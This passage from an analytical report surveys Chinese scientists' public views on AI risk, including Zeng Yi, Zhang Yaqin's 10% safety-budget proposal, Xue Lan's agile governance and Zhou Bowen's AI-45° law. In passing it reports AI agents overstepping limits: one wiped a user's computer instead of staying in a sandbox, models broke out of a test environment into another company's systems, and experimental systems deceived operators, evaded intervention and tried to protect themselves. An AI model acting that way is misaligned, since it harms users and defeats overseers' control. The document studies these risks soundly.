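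Another of Zeng's remarks makes it less clear what "shown to be safe" could mean. On 4 July 2026 he told the World Peace Forum, an international security conference in Beijing, that no AI will ever be completely safe, however people build it. Guancha's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report from a nationalist news site in Shanghai, says he also ruled out AI that is "mathematically possibly safe" (数学上可能安全). That phrase makes little sense and is probably a mistranslation of "provably safe". If so, he was rejecting the remedy in which Yao has the most hope. Developers could then never meet a demand for complete proof, and superintelligence would have to wait forever unless Zeng accepts a lower standard, which he has not specified.

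### How his message changed after 2023

In the spring of 2023 Zeng worried mostly about AI that was not intelligent enough for the jobs people gave it. He told Wenhui Bao that he had signed the open letter for a six-month pause because companies were moving too early and too aggressively, and he doubted that six months would be long enough. In June he published an English-language essay in a state newspaper for foreign readers on how AI might threaten human survival. Superintelligence might one day regard people as ants, he wrote, but near-term AI was the more pressing danger, and it could do serious harm without being AGI. It does not know what life and death are, so it could make a lethal mistake without anyone noticing in time. It could also inflame hatred between people or control weapons.

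By March 2024 Zeng was asking what AI might become. He described a range of possible roles to CGTN in English, from tool to enemy, which allowed for both good and bad outcomes. At Peking University in November 2025 he described much the same roles and said the outcome depends mainly on how people choose to build AI now.

Zeng used the ant comparison again in that lecture. He said that when he asks a generative AI model about ants and people, it usually lists ways to use ants, such as in medicine, jam or animal feed. He asked whether people who fear harm from a superintelligence had ever thought of protecting ants, over which they have overwhelming power. In 2023 he had used the comparison to warn about machines, but now he also used it to criticise people and to lead into his idea of a society in which the strong look after the weak.

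In the January 2026 interview, Zeng put superintelligence at the centre of his case and added the call to slow down. His older concerns remained. In July he told the World Peace Forum that there is always a risk of AI replacing people and causing their extinction, because people have not yet found a way to stop it from exploiting human weaknesses. The 2023 essay had made the same point about weaknesses, but this time Guancha put human extinction in a Chinese headline.

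Four months later Zeng sounded much more reassuring. In Guangming Online's *曾毅："安全这件事，鱼与熊掌可以兼得"* (2026), a Chinese interview from the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 5 November, he said research had shown that developers can make a model very safe without any real loss of ability. The title draws on a saying about having both fish and bear's paw, roughly "have your cake and eat it". Zeng added that stronger safety is not meant to limit development. He said governments should provide it as a public service by warning companies of hidden dangers and helping to remove them, and that countries should tell each other about serious incidents.

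The two messages are compatible if the Wuzhen claim is about present models and the January warning is about superintelligence. Developers might well fix today's leaks and harmful answers with little loss of performance and still have no idea how to align something far more intelligent than themselves. But Guangming Online did not draw that distinction or name the research. In January Zeng had told developers to keep their safeguards even if performance suffered. Someone who saw only the later interview would read that no such sacrifice was necessary, and would have little reason to think anyone needed to slow down.

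### Trusting systems that only seem to understand

Zeng also warns about how people use AI. He told Wenhui Bao in 2023 that AI can help people make decisions but should not make them, because it is not alive and can't bear responsibility. Companies and institutions were already trying to replace people who can bear that responsibility with AI. Fluent answers make this mistake more tempting, because a person who answered that well would seem very clever.

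At the World Peace Forum he connected this habit with loss of control, saying that the time for loss of control has come if people want to give up their responsibility. The phrase usually suggests a system that escapes or resists its operators, but in Zeng's version people may also hand over control voluntarily, one decision at a time, to a system that isn't trying to take it. According to Guancha, he even said that people should never use AI to help them decide anything. Taken literally, this would stop a doctor from using AI to check a diagnosis. He probably meant that people should not let AI decide for them, since he also said there that it should assist people.

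He fears that dependence will weaken the ability to judge as well, much like the "cognitive erosion" on Yao's list. The headline of another report from the forum, *曾毅：生成式AI让人类的大脑越来越扁平* (2026), is his remark that generative AI is making human brains "flatter". At Renmin University he asked whether people whose brains really change as they get used to AI are upgrading themselves or going backwards. In support of the worry, Zhao Yutong's article cites a 2025 study from the MIT Media Lab, which found lower brain activity and poorer recall in students who relied heavily on ChatGPT. The study is some evidence that people think less while a machine is helping them, but it does not establish the permanent change in the brain that Zeng's question assumes.

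Zeng's practical advice is older and more modest than his plans for superintelligence. In the 2023 interview, he told anxious parents that children with spare time should study psychology and some philosophy before rushing to learn about AI, so that they understand what human intelligence is. He also wanted cities to keep places where nobody needs AI and to let people choose whether to use it. Schools and city governments could act on this advice now, because it doesn't depend on a breakthrough in machine empathy.

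## Zhang Yaqin: optimism about AI, with a fixed share of money for safety

Zhang Yaqin's message is the most reassuring of the four. He tells Chinese audiences that AI will raise output, lengthen lives and shorten the working week, and he does not ask anyone to slow down. He thinks people can manage the risks if developers pay for research into them and a person or company is responsible for each system.

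### A two-day week and a robot majority

In 2026 Laoban Lianbo, a business channel that Pear Video runs on the Chinese social network Weibo, posted an interview with Zhang. According to an English account from the World Internet Conference, he was optimistic that in about ten years people might work two days a week for the same pay or more. He said robots could outnumber people by around 2035, and he expected AI to raise life expectancy.

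He had explained more of his reasoning in March 2025, when Global Times, a People's Daily newspaper, interviewed him in Chinese at the Boao Forum, an annual conference on the island of Hainan. He said robots would get better "brains" and cheaper bodies until they cost about as much as phones, and everyone would want one and be able to afford it. They would take over much of the work people now have to do, so two or three working days a week might be enough.

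Zhang is more careful about health. In a public lecture at Tsinghua on 5 December 2025, which the university's magazine *水木清华* (2026) printed in Chinese, he discussed a prediction by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that medicine might cure all diseases within about ten years. Zhang thought this might be too optimistic, but he said AI could greatly shorten drug development.

The robot forecast looks doubtful, partly because of what Zhang himself has said since. In June 2026 he told Waves, a Chinese business outlet, that general-purpose robots for homes and services may need more than ten years, because scientists have not yet solved some of the basic problems. It is hard to see how robots could outnumber people by 2035 without them, unless the count includes very simple machines or software. (He told Global Times that some of the robots people eventually own will be virtual.)

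The two-day week depends not only on technology but also on whether employers and employees take the gains from better machines as free time, higher pay or profit. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour week within a century. Output per person has grown about as much as he expected, but most full-time employees still work more than twice that long. Zhang does not explain why people would choose free time now. An example he gave Pear Video even counts against a two-day week, since people once expected video conferencing to reduce travel, but demand for meeting in person kept growing.

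Other business leaders make similar forecasts. *Bill Gates says a 2-day work week is coming* (Fore, 2025), published in Fortune, reports that Gates, whose company once employed Zhang, predicted a two-day week within ten years. Eric Yuan, the head of the video-call company Zoom, expects three or four days but admits that some jobs will disappear. *Zoom首席执行官:每周三天工作制有望实现* (Burleigh, 2025), a Chinese article on Fortune's site, says that some people may therefore have no work at all. A country could also reach an average of two days because some people had no work, and it would be a much less pleasant place than the one Zhang describes. Zhang says that AI will force societies to rethink jobs and the distribution of income, but he has not told these audiences how.

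### What driverless cars taught him

Zhang's confidence about safety comes partly from his work on driverless cars. He started the Apollo programme as president of Baidu. He told the Tsinghua audience that he gave its team three requirements: "safety, safety, and more safety". He defined this as an accident rate at least ten times lower than human drivers', which the cars had to reach before carrying paying passengers. By his account, they have now driven 200 million kilometres without a serious accident.

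Zhang told young leaders in Beijing that the cars were 17 times safer than people, but two weeks later at Tsinghua he said more than ten times. The Center for China and Globalization, a think tank, published the earlier speech, which he gave in English, with a Chinese translation. Zhang also founded the programme he is praising. But even the lower figure would be a large improvement, and the method is good because it sets a target before launch and compares the machine with people.

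The method works because everyone agrees on what a crash is and people crash often enough to provide a comparison. Neither is true of losing control over a very capable AI. Zeng's reply to the comparison with cars also applies to Zhang.

### Danger grows as AI leaves the screen

Zhang thinks the danger depends mainly on what AI is connected to. At Tsinghua, he described three stages and gave a forecast for each.

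| Stage | What AI acts on | Dangers he names | When AI matches people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Text, images, video | False information, deepfakes, fraud, copyright disputes | Within 5 years |
| Physical | Cars, robots, drones, military systems | Loss of control and malicious use, with greater harm | About 10 years, sooner for cars |
| Biological | The human brain and living bodies | The same, with the greatest harm | Nearly 20 years |

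He considers the dangers of the information stage still controllable. He worries, for example, about a vicious circle in which developers train new models on false material that older models produced. In December 2025 he said AI was already generating more than half of the information on the internet. By March 2026 he put the figure at 65%, according to an article that the World Internet Conference republished, and he called the problem one of the most pressing in AI governance.

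The basic idea is sensible, because a false sentence is easier to ignore than an oncoming car, and someone with a faulty chip in the brain may not be able to tell that anything is wrong. Zhang's stages also give regulators a reason to be stricter with a surgical robot than with a chatbot.

The weakness is that software can do physical and biological harm without a robot or a brain implant. A model that only writes code can help someone shut down a power station, and one that only answers questions can help someone make a pathogen. Zhang's March 2024 version partly allowed for this. Yicai reported in English that its last "layer" of risk was the wide use of AI in economic, financial and military systems. The Tsinghua version has no separate place for finance or power grids, and its biological stage is mostly about connecting brains to computers. A listener could easily conclude that the worst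 dangers are nearly 20 years away.

Writing for Chinese scientists at about the same time, he was much more alarming. In *抓住人工智能大机遇* ("Seize the great opportunity of AI"), an editorial in a late 2025 issue of the journal 科技导报, he put the risk of someone using AI maliciously in connection with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons at "medium", up from "low", on a scale he did not name. He added that models were increasingly deceiving people, escaping constraints and resisting human supervision, especially in new versions. These are all dangers of AI that is still only software, so the editorial is hard to reconcile with his calmer view of the information stage.

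### What 10 per cent would buy

Zhang made his best-known proposal on 24 March 2024 at the China Development Forum, a meeting in Beijing hosted by a research centre of the State Council. Yicai reported that he wanted AI developers to spend 10% of their funds on studying risk. In a Chinese-language paper on his institute's website dated 6 June 2024, *人工智能发展的一些观点* ("Some views on the development of AI"), he specified that companies, national foundations and research institutions should put more than 10% of what they invest in large models into research on AI risk. He included policy research as well as technical work, such as making models easier to interpret.

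Under this rule, a company that spends 10 billion yuan on models would spend at least 1 billion on risk. If Zhou Bowen was roughly right that only 1% of the world's AI resources went into alignment or safety in 2024, safety research would get about ten times as much money. This funding would also grow with investment, so safety teams would not have to argue for it every year. If every developer had to pay, no company would lose ground to its rivals by being careful. The rule would also leave developers nine-tenths of their money for everything else, which makes it easier for industry to accept.

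It is unclear why the figure should be 10%. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a May 2024 paper in Science by Zhang, Yao, Xue and others, asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

The size of the share also matters less than what counts towards it. A company already pays people to stop its chatbot from insulting customers or breaking censorship rules, and it could call that work risk research and reach 10% without learning anything about loss of control. Zhang names no auditor or penalty. If the rule were voluntary, the companies that followed it would pay for research that their rivals could read for free.

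A larger problem is that spending does not guarantee results. At WAIC in July 2026, Yoshua Bengio said that safeguards might still not improve as fast as AI's abilities, according to the Economic Information Daily, a Chinese newspaper. Nobody knows how difficult the remaining problems are, so ten times more money might or might not close that gap. Zhang's three stages also suggest that a share large enough for chatbots may be too small for robots and brain implants. He can answer that "more than 10%" is a minimum, but he gives no rule for raising it.

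Zhang was stricter at Baidu, where the cars could not go into commercial service until they reached a target he had set. For AI in general he sets a budget instead, so a developer could spend its 10% on safety, find that its model deceived its testers, and release the model anyway. Zhang partly fills this gap in the June 2024 paper, where he also asks for safety assessments of the most advanced models and for "red lines", including a ban on AI that copies or improves itself without explicit human approval. But he does not say who would stop a developer that crossed a red line.

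### Someone to answer for every agent

AI agents are programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. On 25 March 2026, at a Boao session on applying AI across industries, Zhang said that every agent must have a clearly responsible party, according to GMT8 Press' *Zhang Yaqin* (2026), an English version of a news flash. *Asia turns a new leaf in its AI ascent* (Li, 2026), an English article for China Daily, lists this among three measures Zhang proposed at the session, along with labels on AI-generated content and a ban on unrestricted self-replication.

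The rule goes back to the June 2024 paper, where Zhang called a robot a "subordinate" (从属体) that must correspond to a person, a company or another legal entity. If the robot causes trouble, investigators can trace responsibility to that person or entity. This keeps people from blaming the machine and gives companies a reason to be careful before an accident, because they know who will be held responsible.

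Chinese officials and scientists have since worked on the details. At a computing conference in October 2026, Yu Rui, a researcher at an institute of the Ministry of Public Security, said that AI agents cannot bear legal responsibility, so the people, organisations or platforms behind them must. He wanted every agent to have a digital identity that others can check and trace, China Youth Daily reported.

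A case from the same conference shows how hard the rule can be to apply. Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua, said that one of his students had told an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside a sandbox, a sealed environment for tests. The agent instead tried it on the student's work computer and wiped all the data. The student gave the order, but another company may have built the model, and somebody else may have designed the sandbox. A register would identify all of them, but a court would still have to divide the blame. Chen Xiaoping, a roboticist at the University of Science and Technology of China, told a Beijing forum in July that this is harder when nobody can see how the AI reached its decision, according to China News Service.

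Knowing who is responsible does not always prevent harm either. The same report describes how OpenAI models broke out of a test environment during an internal evaluation and got into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Everyone knew whose models they were. Criminals will not register their agents, and Zhang expects about 80% of models to be open, meaning people can download them and run their own copies. No company could pay adequate compensation for a disaster that killed millions of people. His rule is therefore best suited to ordinary accidents and fraud, which are also the most common cases.

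### How much of his message is about risk

Zhang is a co-founder of IDAIS, and his institute's website carries the group's April 2026 statement, but in popular video he can sound carefree. In June 2026 he was the first guest in a new series of an online talk show by the news app Toutiao, hosted by the television presenter Yang Lan and sponsored by the state telecoms company China Mobile. According to *杨澜对话张亚勤：抢抓智能体产业爆发风口* (2026), a promotional write-up in Chinese, he said that the world belongs to optimists. The article mentions the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger that people are raising, and quotes Zhang as confident that people can make the tiger "lovable and obedient". It also says, outside the quotation marks, that they must first deal with the risks.

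His 2025 book *智能涌现* ("The Emergence of Intelligence") reached many readers through a digest that its publisher placed with 量子位 (2025), a Chinese technology outlet. The digest repeats the June 2024 paper's lists of trends in AI and driverless cars almost item by item but leaves out the five proposals on governance. Zhang discussed the book in public with the economist Zhu Min that September, and they talked mainly about AGI and innovation in China and the United States, according to Tsinghua University PBC School of Finance's *Zhu Min in Dialogue with Zhang Yaqin* (2025).

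A rough count of the published words gives these shares for risk and governance together:

| Text or appearance | Language and audience | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Institute paper, June 2024 | Chinese, specialists | 25% |
| Global Times interview, March 2025 | Chinese, newspaper readers | 12% |
| Publisher's digest of the book, April 2025 | Chinese, possible buyers | 0% |
| Speech to young leaders, November 2025 | English, international audience in Beijing | 5% |
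| Journal editorial, late 2025 | Chinese, scientists | Nearly 20% |
| Tsinghua lecture, December 2025 | Chinese, students and the public | 7% |
| Yang Lan's programme, June 2026 (write-up only) | Chinese, Toutiao users | 10% |
| Pear Video interview, 2026 (English account) | Chinese, Weibo users | One remark |

The obvious defence of Zhang is that he believes both that AI is promising and that it is risky, and that which belief people hear depends on the format. A business channel wants a striking forecast about working hours, and a sponsor that sells mobile networks has little use for a discussion of rogue AI. There is good evidence for this defence. In one short speech, he told the young leaders that he was "very optimistic" and that "the risk for AI is real". He told Global Times that people should take AI risk as seriously as nuclear weapons, and later added that they could overcome the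 technical risks. Asked for the biggest current risk, he named "AI isolation" (AI隔离), the division of the world into separate AI systems for political reasons.

But the format does not explain the Tsinghua lecture, where Zhang had plenty of time and could choose his own subjects. He introduced risk as "the most important thing", spent about 7% of the lecture on it, and ended that part by saying that people have always been able to manage the advanced tools they invent. He seems to take the danger seriously but to expect other clever people to deal with it.

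He also has a stake in the industry. Waves reported that ten companies from his institute had raised about 15 billion yuan and were worth about 150 billion. Zhang told the interviewer that such valuations mean little and warned that investors may be paying too much for AI companies.

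## Xue Lan: the risks are serious and an active state can govern them

Xue Lan relies on government, whereas Zhang relies on safety budgets and responsible owners. Xue thinks loss of control is the most worrying danger of AI, and that a state can keep people in charge if it acts early and keeps correcting its rules. He is partly defending his own work, because the national committee he chairs listed "agile governance", the method he recommends, among its principles for AI in 2019.

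### A warning in a conversation about China's success

Xue both warned about AI and offered reassurance in his People's Daily interview of late July 2026. The journalist Yang Qiaochu interviewed him in Chinese, apparently during WAIC, for a series whose name Pekingnology translates as "Let's Talk It Through". The headline question was what people should do about AI's challenge to human agency (主体性), their ability to think and decide for themselves.

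Xue named misuse, loss of control and effects on society as the three main risks. He said past experience is no guide to new problems, because societies once had decades or even a century to absorb a technology, but one can now arrive "like a tsunami". He also said people must keep ultimate control over AI systems. His most specific fear was that AI might keep improving itself without engineers, so that nobody could know how capable it would become. He said this stage "must be avoided".

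Xue often acknowledges a worry and offers reassurance in the same answer. Yang asked how civilisation could advance if people gave up their creativity to machines trained on the past. Xue called the question extremely important, then said that no other country is as proactive as China in guiding AI, because China quickly introduces laws when a problem emerges. He accepted that AI may lead to "cognitive offloading", the habit of letting a tool do one's thinking. But he added that people who master the tools and stay curious and creative have no reason to think AI will make those qualities obsolete.

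Xue praises China for reacting quickly with laws, but his warning about loss of control calls for preparation. China's lead in regulating the most capable models is also doubtful. In spring 2024, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs (2024), Xue himself pointed to the European Union's AI Act and to a White House order that required developers to notify the government when training the most powerful systems. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which strengthens Xue's comparison with the United States, but the European law still requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks.

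Yang did much to steer the conversation. When Xue said that misuse and loss of control had already begun to emerge, Yang summed this up as preparing for problems before they occur, and Xue agreed. Yang spoke 25 times in the translation but never asked why loss of control worried Xue most or what it would look like. Yang invited praise by asking whether any other country had made comparable declarations, what enables China to lead, and whether the party has a consistent philosophy of governing new technology. Yang also brought up an account of Chinese Communists' interest in relativity at their wartime base in Yan'an.

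Xue praised Xi's "vision and foresight" after only a general remark about technology and responsibility. Asked about the party's philosophy, he said it is not rigid and continually adjusts to changing times, which is also how he describes good regulation.

He was less accommodating toward companies, saying that society cannot let the developers of large models push it along without a say in the direction, and that the wealth from AI should not go only to them. Unprompted, he added that more and more insiders wonder whether AI development should pause. When Yang asked whether a pause could work, Xue described AI self-improvement, which is a reason to want a pause, but he did not say whether one was possible or whether China should support it.

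### The second risk on the list

Xue usually sorts the risks into three groups, but the middle one changes from one occasion to the next.

| Occasion | Language and audience | How he described the risk from the technology itself |
|---|---|---|
| Lecture, 1 April 2024 | Chinese, academic conference | Errors at the lowest level; at the highest, AGI that might become uncontrollable and threaten human survival |
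| Forum in Shenzhen, 23 January 2026 | English report, Hong Kong edition of China Daily | Technical flaws, such as hallucinations |
| China Development Forum, 23 March 2026 | English newsletter, officials and executives | Hallucinations in AI agents |
| People's Daily interview, July 2026 | Chinese, newspaper readers | Loss of control |
| People's Daily article, 20 August 2026 | Chinese, readers of the theory page | "Technological failure", including systems that people fail to control |

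The Shenzhen version is the mildest. *Experts call for better governance to deal with AI risks* (Zhou, 2026) reports Xue's warning that hallucinations, the false statements that AI models make with confidence, can lead to biased decisions. It doesn't mention his worry about losing control of AI, but it is a short news item about several speakers, so he may have said more.

He was far more explicit in the 2024 lecture, where he asked what conflicts might arise between "silicon-based and carbon-based civilizations" and said that this level of risk concerned the survival of human society. Some technical experts had told him in 2020 that it was too early to discuss governance. He said they changed their minds because ChatGPT made them think AGI could come much sooner.

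The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, has a category called "malfunctions" that covers both unreliable answers and loss of control. Xue's middle category may be equally broad, which would make the labels easier to reconcile. But unreliable answers and loss of control need different treatment. Users can discover that a chatbot invents court cases, and its developer can then improve it. Nobody can count on finding and fixing the faults of a system that resists correction.

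### Rules for a technology that will not wait

Scholars of regulation call it the "pacing problem" when technology changes faster than the rules that govern it. Xue thinks AI has made this problem unusually bad. In June 2026 he discussed it in English with Kaiser Kuo, who hosts a podcast on Chinese affairs, at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian. According to Kuo's *Agile Governance*, Xue said that leading models now change within months or even weeks, and that AI touches nearly every part of life, while biotechnology affects only certain sectors.

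He said that careful regulators normally gather the evidence, try to close every gap, consult experts and the affected groups, and take the text through a formal process. By the time they finish, the technology has changed. Xi raised the same difficulty in his July speech at WAIC, which People's Daily printed, when he asked how governance can keep up (治理如何跟上) as technology challenges ethics.

Agile governance is Xue's answer. His most compact definition comes from an event on Capitol Hill in April 2026, which the Institute for AI International Governance's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) records in English. It has three parts:

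1. **Quick rules that officials can correct.** Regulators stop trying to be comprehensive and accurate all the time. They accept some holes because they can "update later".
2. **Cooperation between regulators and companies.** The two sides stop playing cat and mouse and work on the risks together.
3. **Light punishment.** Officials avoid heavy penalties where a nudge may work, except when there is clear danger to the public interest.

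Xue's claim that an active state can govern these risks rests on what companies and the government each don't know. He told the China Development Forum in 2024 that companies may not know what worries the government most, while the government may not know what dangers a new technology brings. A regulator that only looks for rule-breaking will miss dangers that neither side yet understands. The weakness of relying on companies for information is that regulators may come to share their view of what is safe.

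The World Economic Forum had already used the phrase as the title of a 2018 white paper on policymaking, *Agile Governance*. The Chinese government has not always followed the third part. In 2021 it fined the online retailer Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan during a crackdown on technology companies, a period Kuo raised in the interview.

### How it worked for chatbots

Xue's example is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, published a draft in April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. Companies and scholars commented on it, and in July seven government bodies issued a much-changed final version, which took effect on 15 August.

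| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final version, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more so |
| Unlawful output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop and remove the output, correct the model, report to the authorities |
| Fines under these rules | Up to 100,000 yuan | None, though officials can suspend a service and other laws still apply |
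| Research with no public service in China | No explicit exemption | Exempt |

This case shows all three parts of Xue's method. The government acted quickly and called the result "interim". It listened to objections, including that nobody can guarantee the truth of billions of web pages. It replaced its new fines with warnings and orders to correct mistakes. Officials then filled some of the gaps, for example with rules on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect in September 2025.

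The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the measures give the public little protection and do more to help the industry, partly by signalling official support. If she is right, cooperation and light punishment may have made the rules easier for companies without making AI much safer.

The measures are stricter about politics. *Navigating China's Regulatory Approach to Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* describes them as focused particularly on the safety and security of information content. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must have it assessed and register its algorithm, and in practice companies do this before launch. So the Chinese state checks in advance when it considers the danger serious enough, and it could do the same for loss of control.

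### When there may be no second attempt

Officials could correct the rules for chatbots later because the early mistakes were small. When a bad answer reached some users, the provider removed it and officials learned something for the next version of the rules. But *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which Xue co-wrote with Yao and Zhang Yaqin, lists "an irreversible loss of human control" among the risks. Nobody would be able to update the rules after such a loss.

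The interim measures exempt research, but the self-improvement that Xue fears would probably begin inside a laboratory, before any public service existed. The OpenAI agent got around its restrictions during training, and the models that reached Hugging Face's systems did so during an internal evaluation. The measures would not have applied to either case, even if it had happened in China.

Xue's preference for learning from experience is clearest in *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), a lecture in Chinese at Tsinghua that his hosts published on 30 July. He compared today's large models to early car engines. Cars became truly useful only when they had roads, petrol stations, insurance, driving licences and traffic laws, most of which developed between about 1910 and 1945. He said that AI needs its own institutions, such as audits, certification and rules on who is liable when a system fails,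 and that people must retain the final authority.

This is a persuasive account of why hospitals and factories have been slow to benefit from AI, but the lecture does not discuss catastrophe. Like Liang Zheng's comparison with brakes and airbags, the account assumes that people survive the early failures, and Xue's own image of the tsunami suggests that society may not have another 35 years to learn from them. He has also urged AI companies to learn from how the nuclear power industry regulates itself, but nuclear operators did not found their world association until 1989, three years after Chernobyl.

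Still, a slow and thorough law is not obviously safer. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, ChatGPT appeared the following year, and lawmakers then had to add provisions for general-purpose models before the act came into force in August 2024. A rough rule requiring laboratories to report dangerous behaviour, for example, would do more good this year than a perfect one in five years. Xue's proposal to act before the rules are complete therefore suits a catastrophic risk quite well, though his plan to fix the holes later may fail.

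How badly it fails depends on whether dangerous systems show small warning signs before they cause a disaster. Some have already appeared. In *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods*, published on the theory page of People's Daily, Xue and Chen (2026) wrote that AI systems in experiments had deceived operators, evaded intervention and tried to protect themselves. They added that most of this had happened in simulations, but that the potential risks "cannot be ignored". Regulators can learn from such results without waiting for real harm. But a deceptive system may also hide the warning signs, which is a problem for Yao's safety benchmarks too.

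Others have put the objection to Chinese audiences more directly. At the China Development Forum in March 2026, the Nobel laureate Christopher Pissarides, on the same panel as Xue, said that governing AI too late could easily cause irreversible damage, according to the China Development Research Foundation's *Symposium on AI Governance* (2026). He wanted high-risk applications to pass stress tests in a controlled environment before regulators approved them. In September, Yang argued in *How to tackle ethical challenges by technologies through adaptive governance?* (2026) that governance after the fact works poorly for AI that learns and evolves by itself. The article appeared in Study Times, the newspaper of the Central Party School.

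Xue has part of an answer, because his method treats different kinds of risk differently. *Agile Governance Practices in Artificial Intelligence* (Xue, Jia and Zhao, 2024), a Chinese article for scholars and officials, proposes sorting AI risks into classes and matching each class with its own set of policy tools. On the panel with Pissarides, Xue recommended preventive controls for AI agents. Developers would restrict an agent's permissions to what it needed and monitor it throughout a task so that people could step in. He was concerned about a danger that already existed. Researchers had examined 3,984 add-on "skills" for OpenClaw, a popular agent, and found security problems in 36.8% of them.

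These controls would also help against loss of control, at least while the agent cannot get around them. But they lack a rule for stopping. Under Xue's definition, officials may punish heavily when there is "clear danger", but he said at the same event in Washington that people may not be able to foresee AI risks. A company could continue a risky experiment because the danger was not yet clear, and by the time it was, punishment might be useless.

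The 2024 Science paper goes further than anything Xue told People's Daily. He and his co-authors wanted companies to commit in advance to specific safety measures if their models showed specific dangerous abilities, and governments to be ready to halt development where necessary. This would fit agile governance, since officials could revise the list of abilities as they learned more. In their August article, Xue and Chen called for "policy reserves" (rules officials prepare before they need them), but they did not say which model ability should trigger them.

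## Other scientists: from support for a pause to doubt that machines understand

Other senior scientists, including Zheng Nanning at WAIC, also warn Chinese readers about AI, but they disagree about what makes it dangerous. Huang Tiejun (黄铁军) and Zhou Bowen, who lead state-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai, expect machines to become very powerful. Zhang Bo (张钹) and Wu Hequan (邬贺铨), two older academicians, focus on how much today's systems get wrong. Zhang Hongjiang (张宏江), a computer scientist turned investor, worries about human survival and jobs.

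### Huang Tiejun: a pause, then stronger shields

Huang is a professor at Peking University and chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit laboratory. In January 2015 he asked readers of China Reading Weekly, a Chinese newspaper about books, whether people could build a "superbrain". He saw no fundamental obstacle to copying the human brain in hardware or simulation. The copy could work without rest, cooperate at any scale and keep improving itself, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in the English-language newsletter Logogram. Huang hoped it would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people, but he admitted nobody knew whether it would be an angel or a devil.

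He later co-wrote the 2021 paper with Gao Wen on the risks of AGI. It lists three sources of danger: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and machine consciousness that nobody can control. Its remedies are much less clear. The paper proposes using evolutionary algorithms to give machines human values, then calls this extremely difficult and concludes that the only way is to simulate a whole brain.

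In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. At least two well-known scientists in China signed it. Logogram names Huang, and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists Zeng Yi. Zeng gave his reasons in an interview with Shen (2023) for Wenhui Bao, saying that generative models could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks, and that AI might be a more urgent challenge than climate change. The sources used here do not give Huang's reasons.

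No Chinese laboratory had a model as good as GPT-4 at the time, so a pause would have held back American companies while Chinese ones caught up. Both men may have signed sincerely, but their signatures are weak evidence that either would have asked a leading Chinese laboratory to stop.

By mid-2025 Huang's advice had changed. When an interviewer asked whether it was contradictory to push for both capability and safety, he answered that people shouldn't blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp, but should build stronger shields. The Chinese word for "contradiction", 矛盾, literally means "spear-shield" and comes from an old story about a merchant who boasted that his spears could pierce anything and his shields could stop anything. A bystander asked what would happen if he used one against the other, and the merchant had no answer.

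Huang's two positions are compatible if the purpose of a pause is to build shields. The 2023 letter asked laboratories to spend six months on shared safety rules, and it did not oppose AI development in general. Logogram similarly argues that a pause interrupts the sharpening of the spear but does not dull it. But if slowing down is the wrong response to a sharp spear, it is hard to see why it was right in 2023, when the spear was much blunter. Huang did not withdraw his support for the letter, and in the same interview he credited it with delaying GPT-5. That is implausible because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime.

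Defenses against AI's risks are also scarce. Huang has called for as much investment in dealing with the risks as in development, though he doubts it will happen. BAAI has not produced much safety research.

He sounded calmer still in June 2026, when he spoke to reporters at BAAI's annual conference. In 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026), a Chinese-language interview in a technology outlet, he said that AI already behaves in some ways as if it were conscious, but lacks consciousness in the narrow human sense. He called self-improving AI "feasible but uncontrollable" (可行但不可控), though he did not want to exaggerate the danger. He said AI and people might coexist rationally because AI needs electricity and people need food.

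The argument from food and electricity is weak, because farms and power stations can compete for the same land and water, and people need electricity too. The word "uncontrollable" also fits badly with his advice about shields. Engineers can design a shield against a spear they have examined, but a system that kept improving itself would keep changing after they examined it. Xue Lan told People's Daily that this stage of self-improvement must be avoided.

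Huang may be more relaxed because he has never been sure that people need to stay in charge. He has described AGI as a future "guardian" and "expander" of human civilisation, which would spread into space while people watched over the earth. At the 2026 conference he compared people and AI to parents and children, the Economic Observer reported in Chinese. Parents don't expect to control their children for ever. On this reading, he has hoped for a kindly successor since 2015, even as his views on pausing have changed.

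### Zhou Bowen: safety should rise as fast as capability

At WAIC in July 2024, Zhou proposed the "AI-45° Law", which presents the idea of balance as a graph. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, sets it out in detail. The horizontal axis shows an AI system's capability and the vertical axis shows its safety. If both improve at the same rate, the system moves along a line at 45 degrees.

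A system falls below the line when its capability outruns its safety. Yang and colleagues call the result "crippled AI" and think that the whole field is in this condition. They mark two boundaries in the area below the line:

- **The yellow line** is an early warning that a model is approaching a dangerous level of ability. Models that have not reached it need only basic tests, and those beyond it need stricter safeguards.
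- **The red line** marks possible catastrophe. The paper takes its examples from IDAIS: AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, helps to build weapons, carries out serious cyberattacks or deceives people.

A system can also be too far above the line. According to Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025), an English article for foreign readers, brief departures from it in either direction are acceptable, but staying above or below it for long would hinder development and industrial use.

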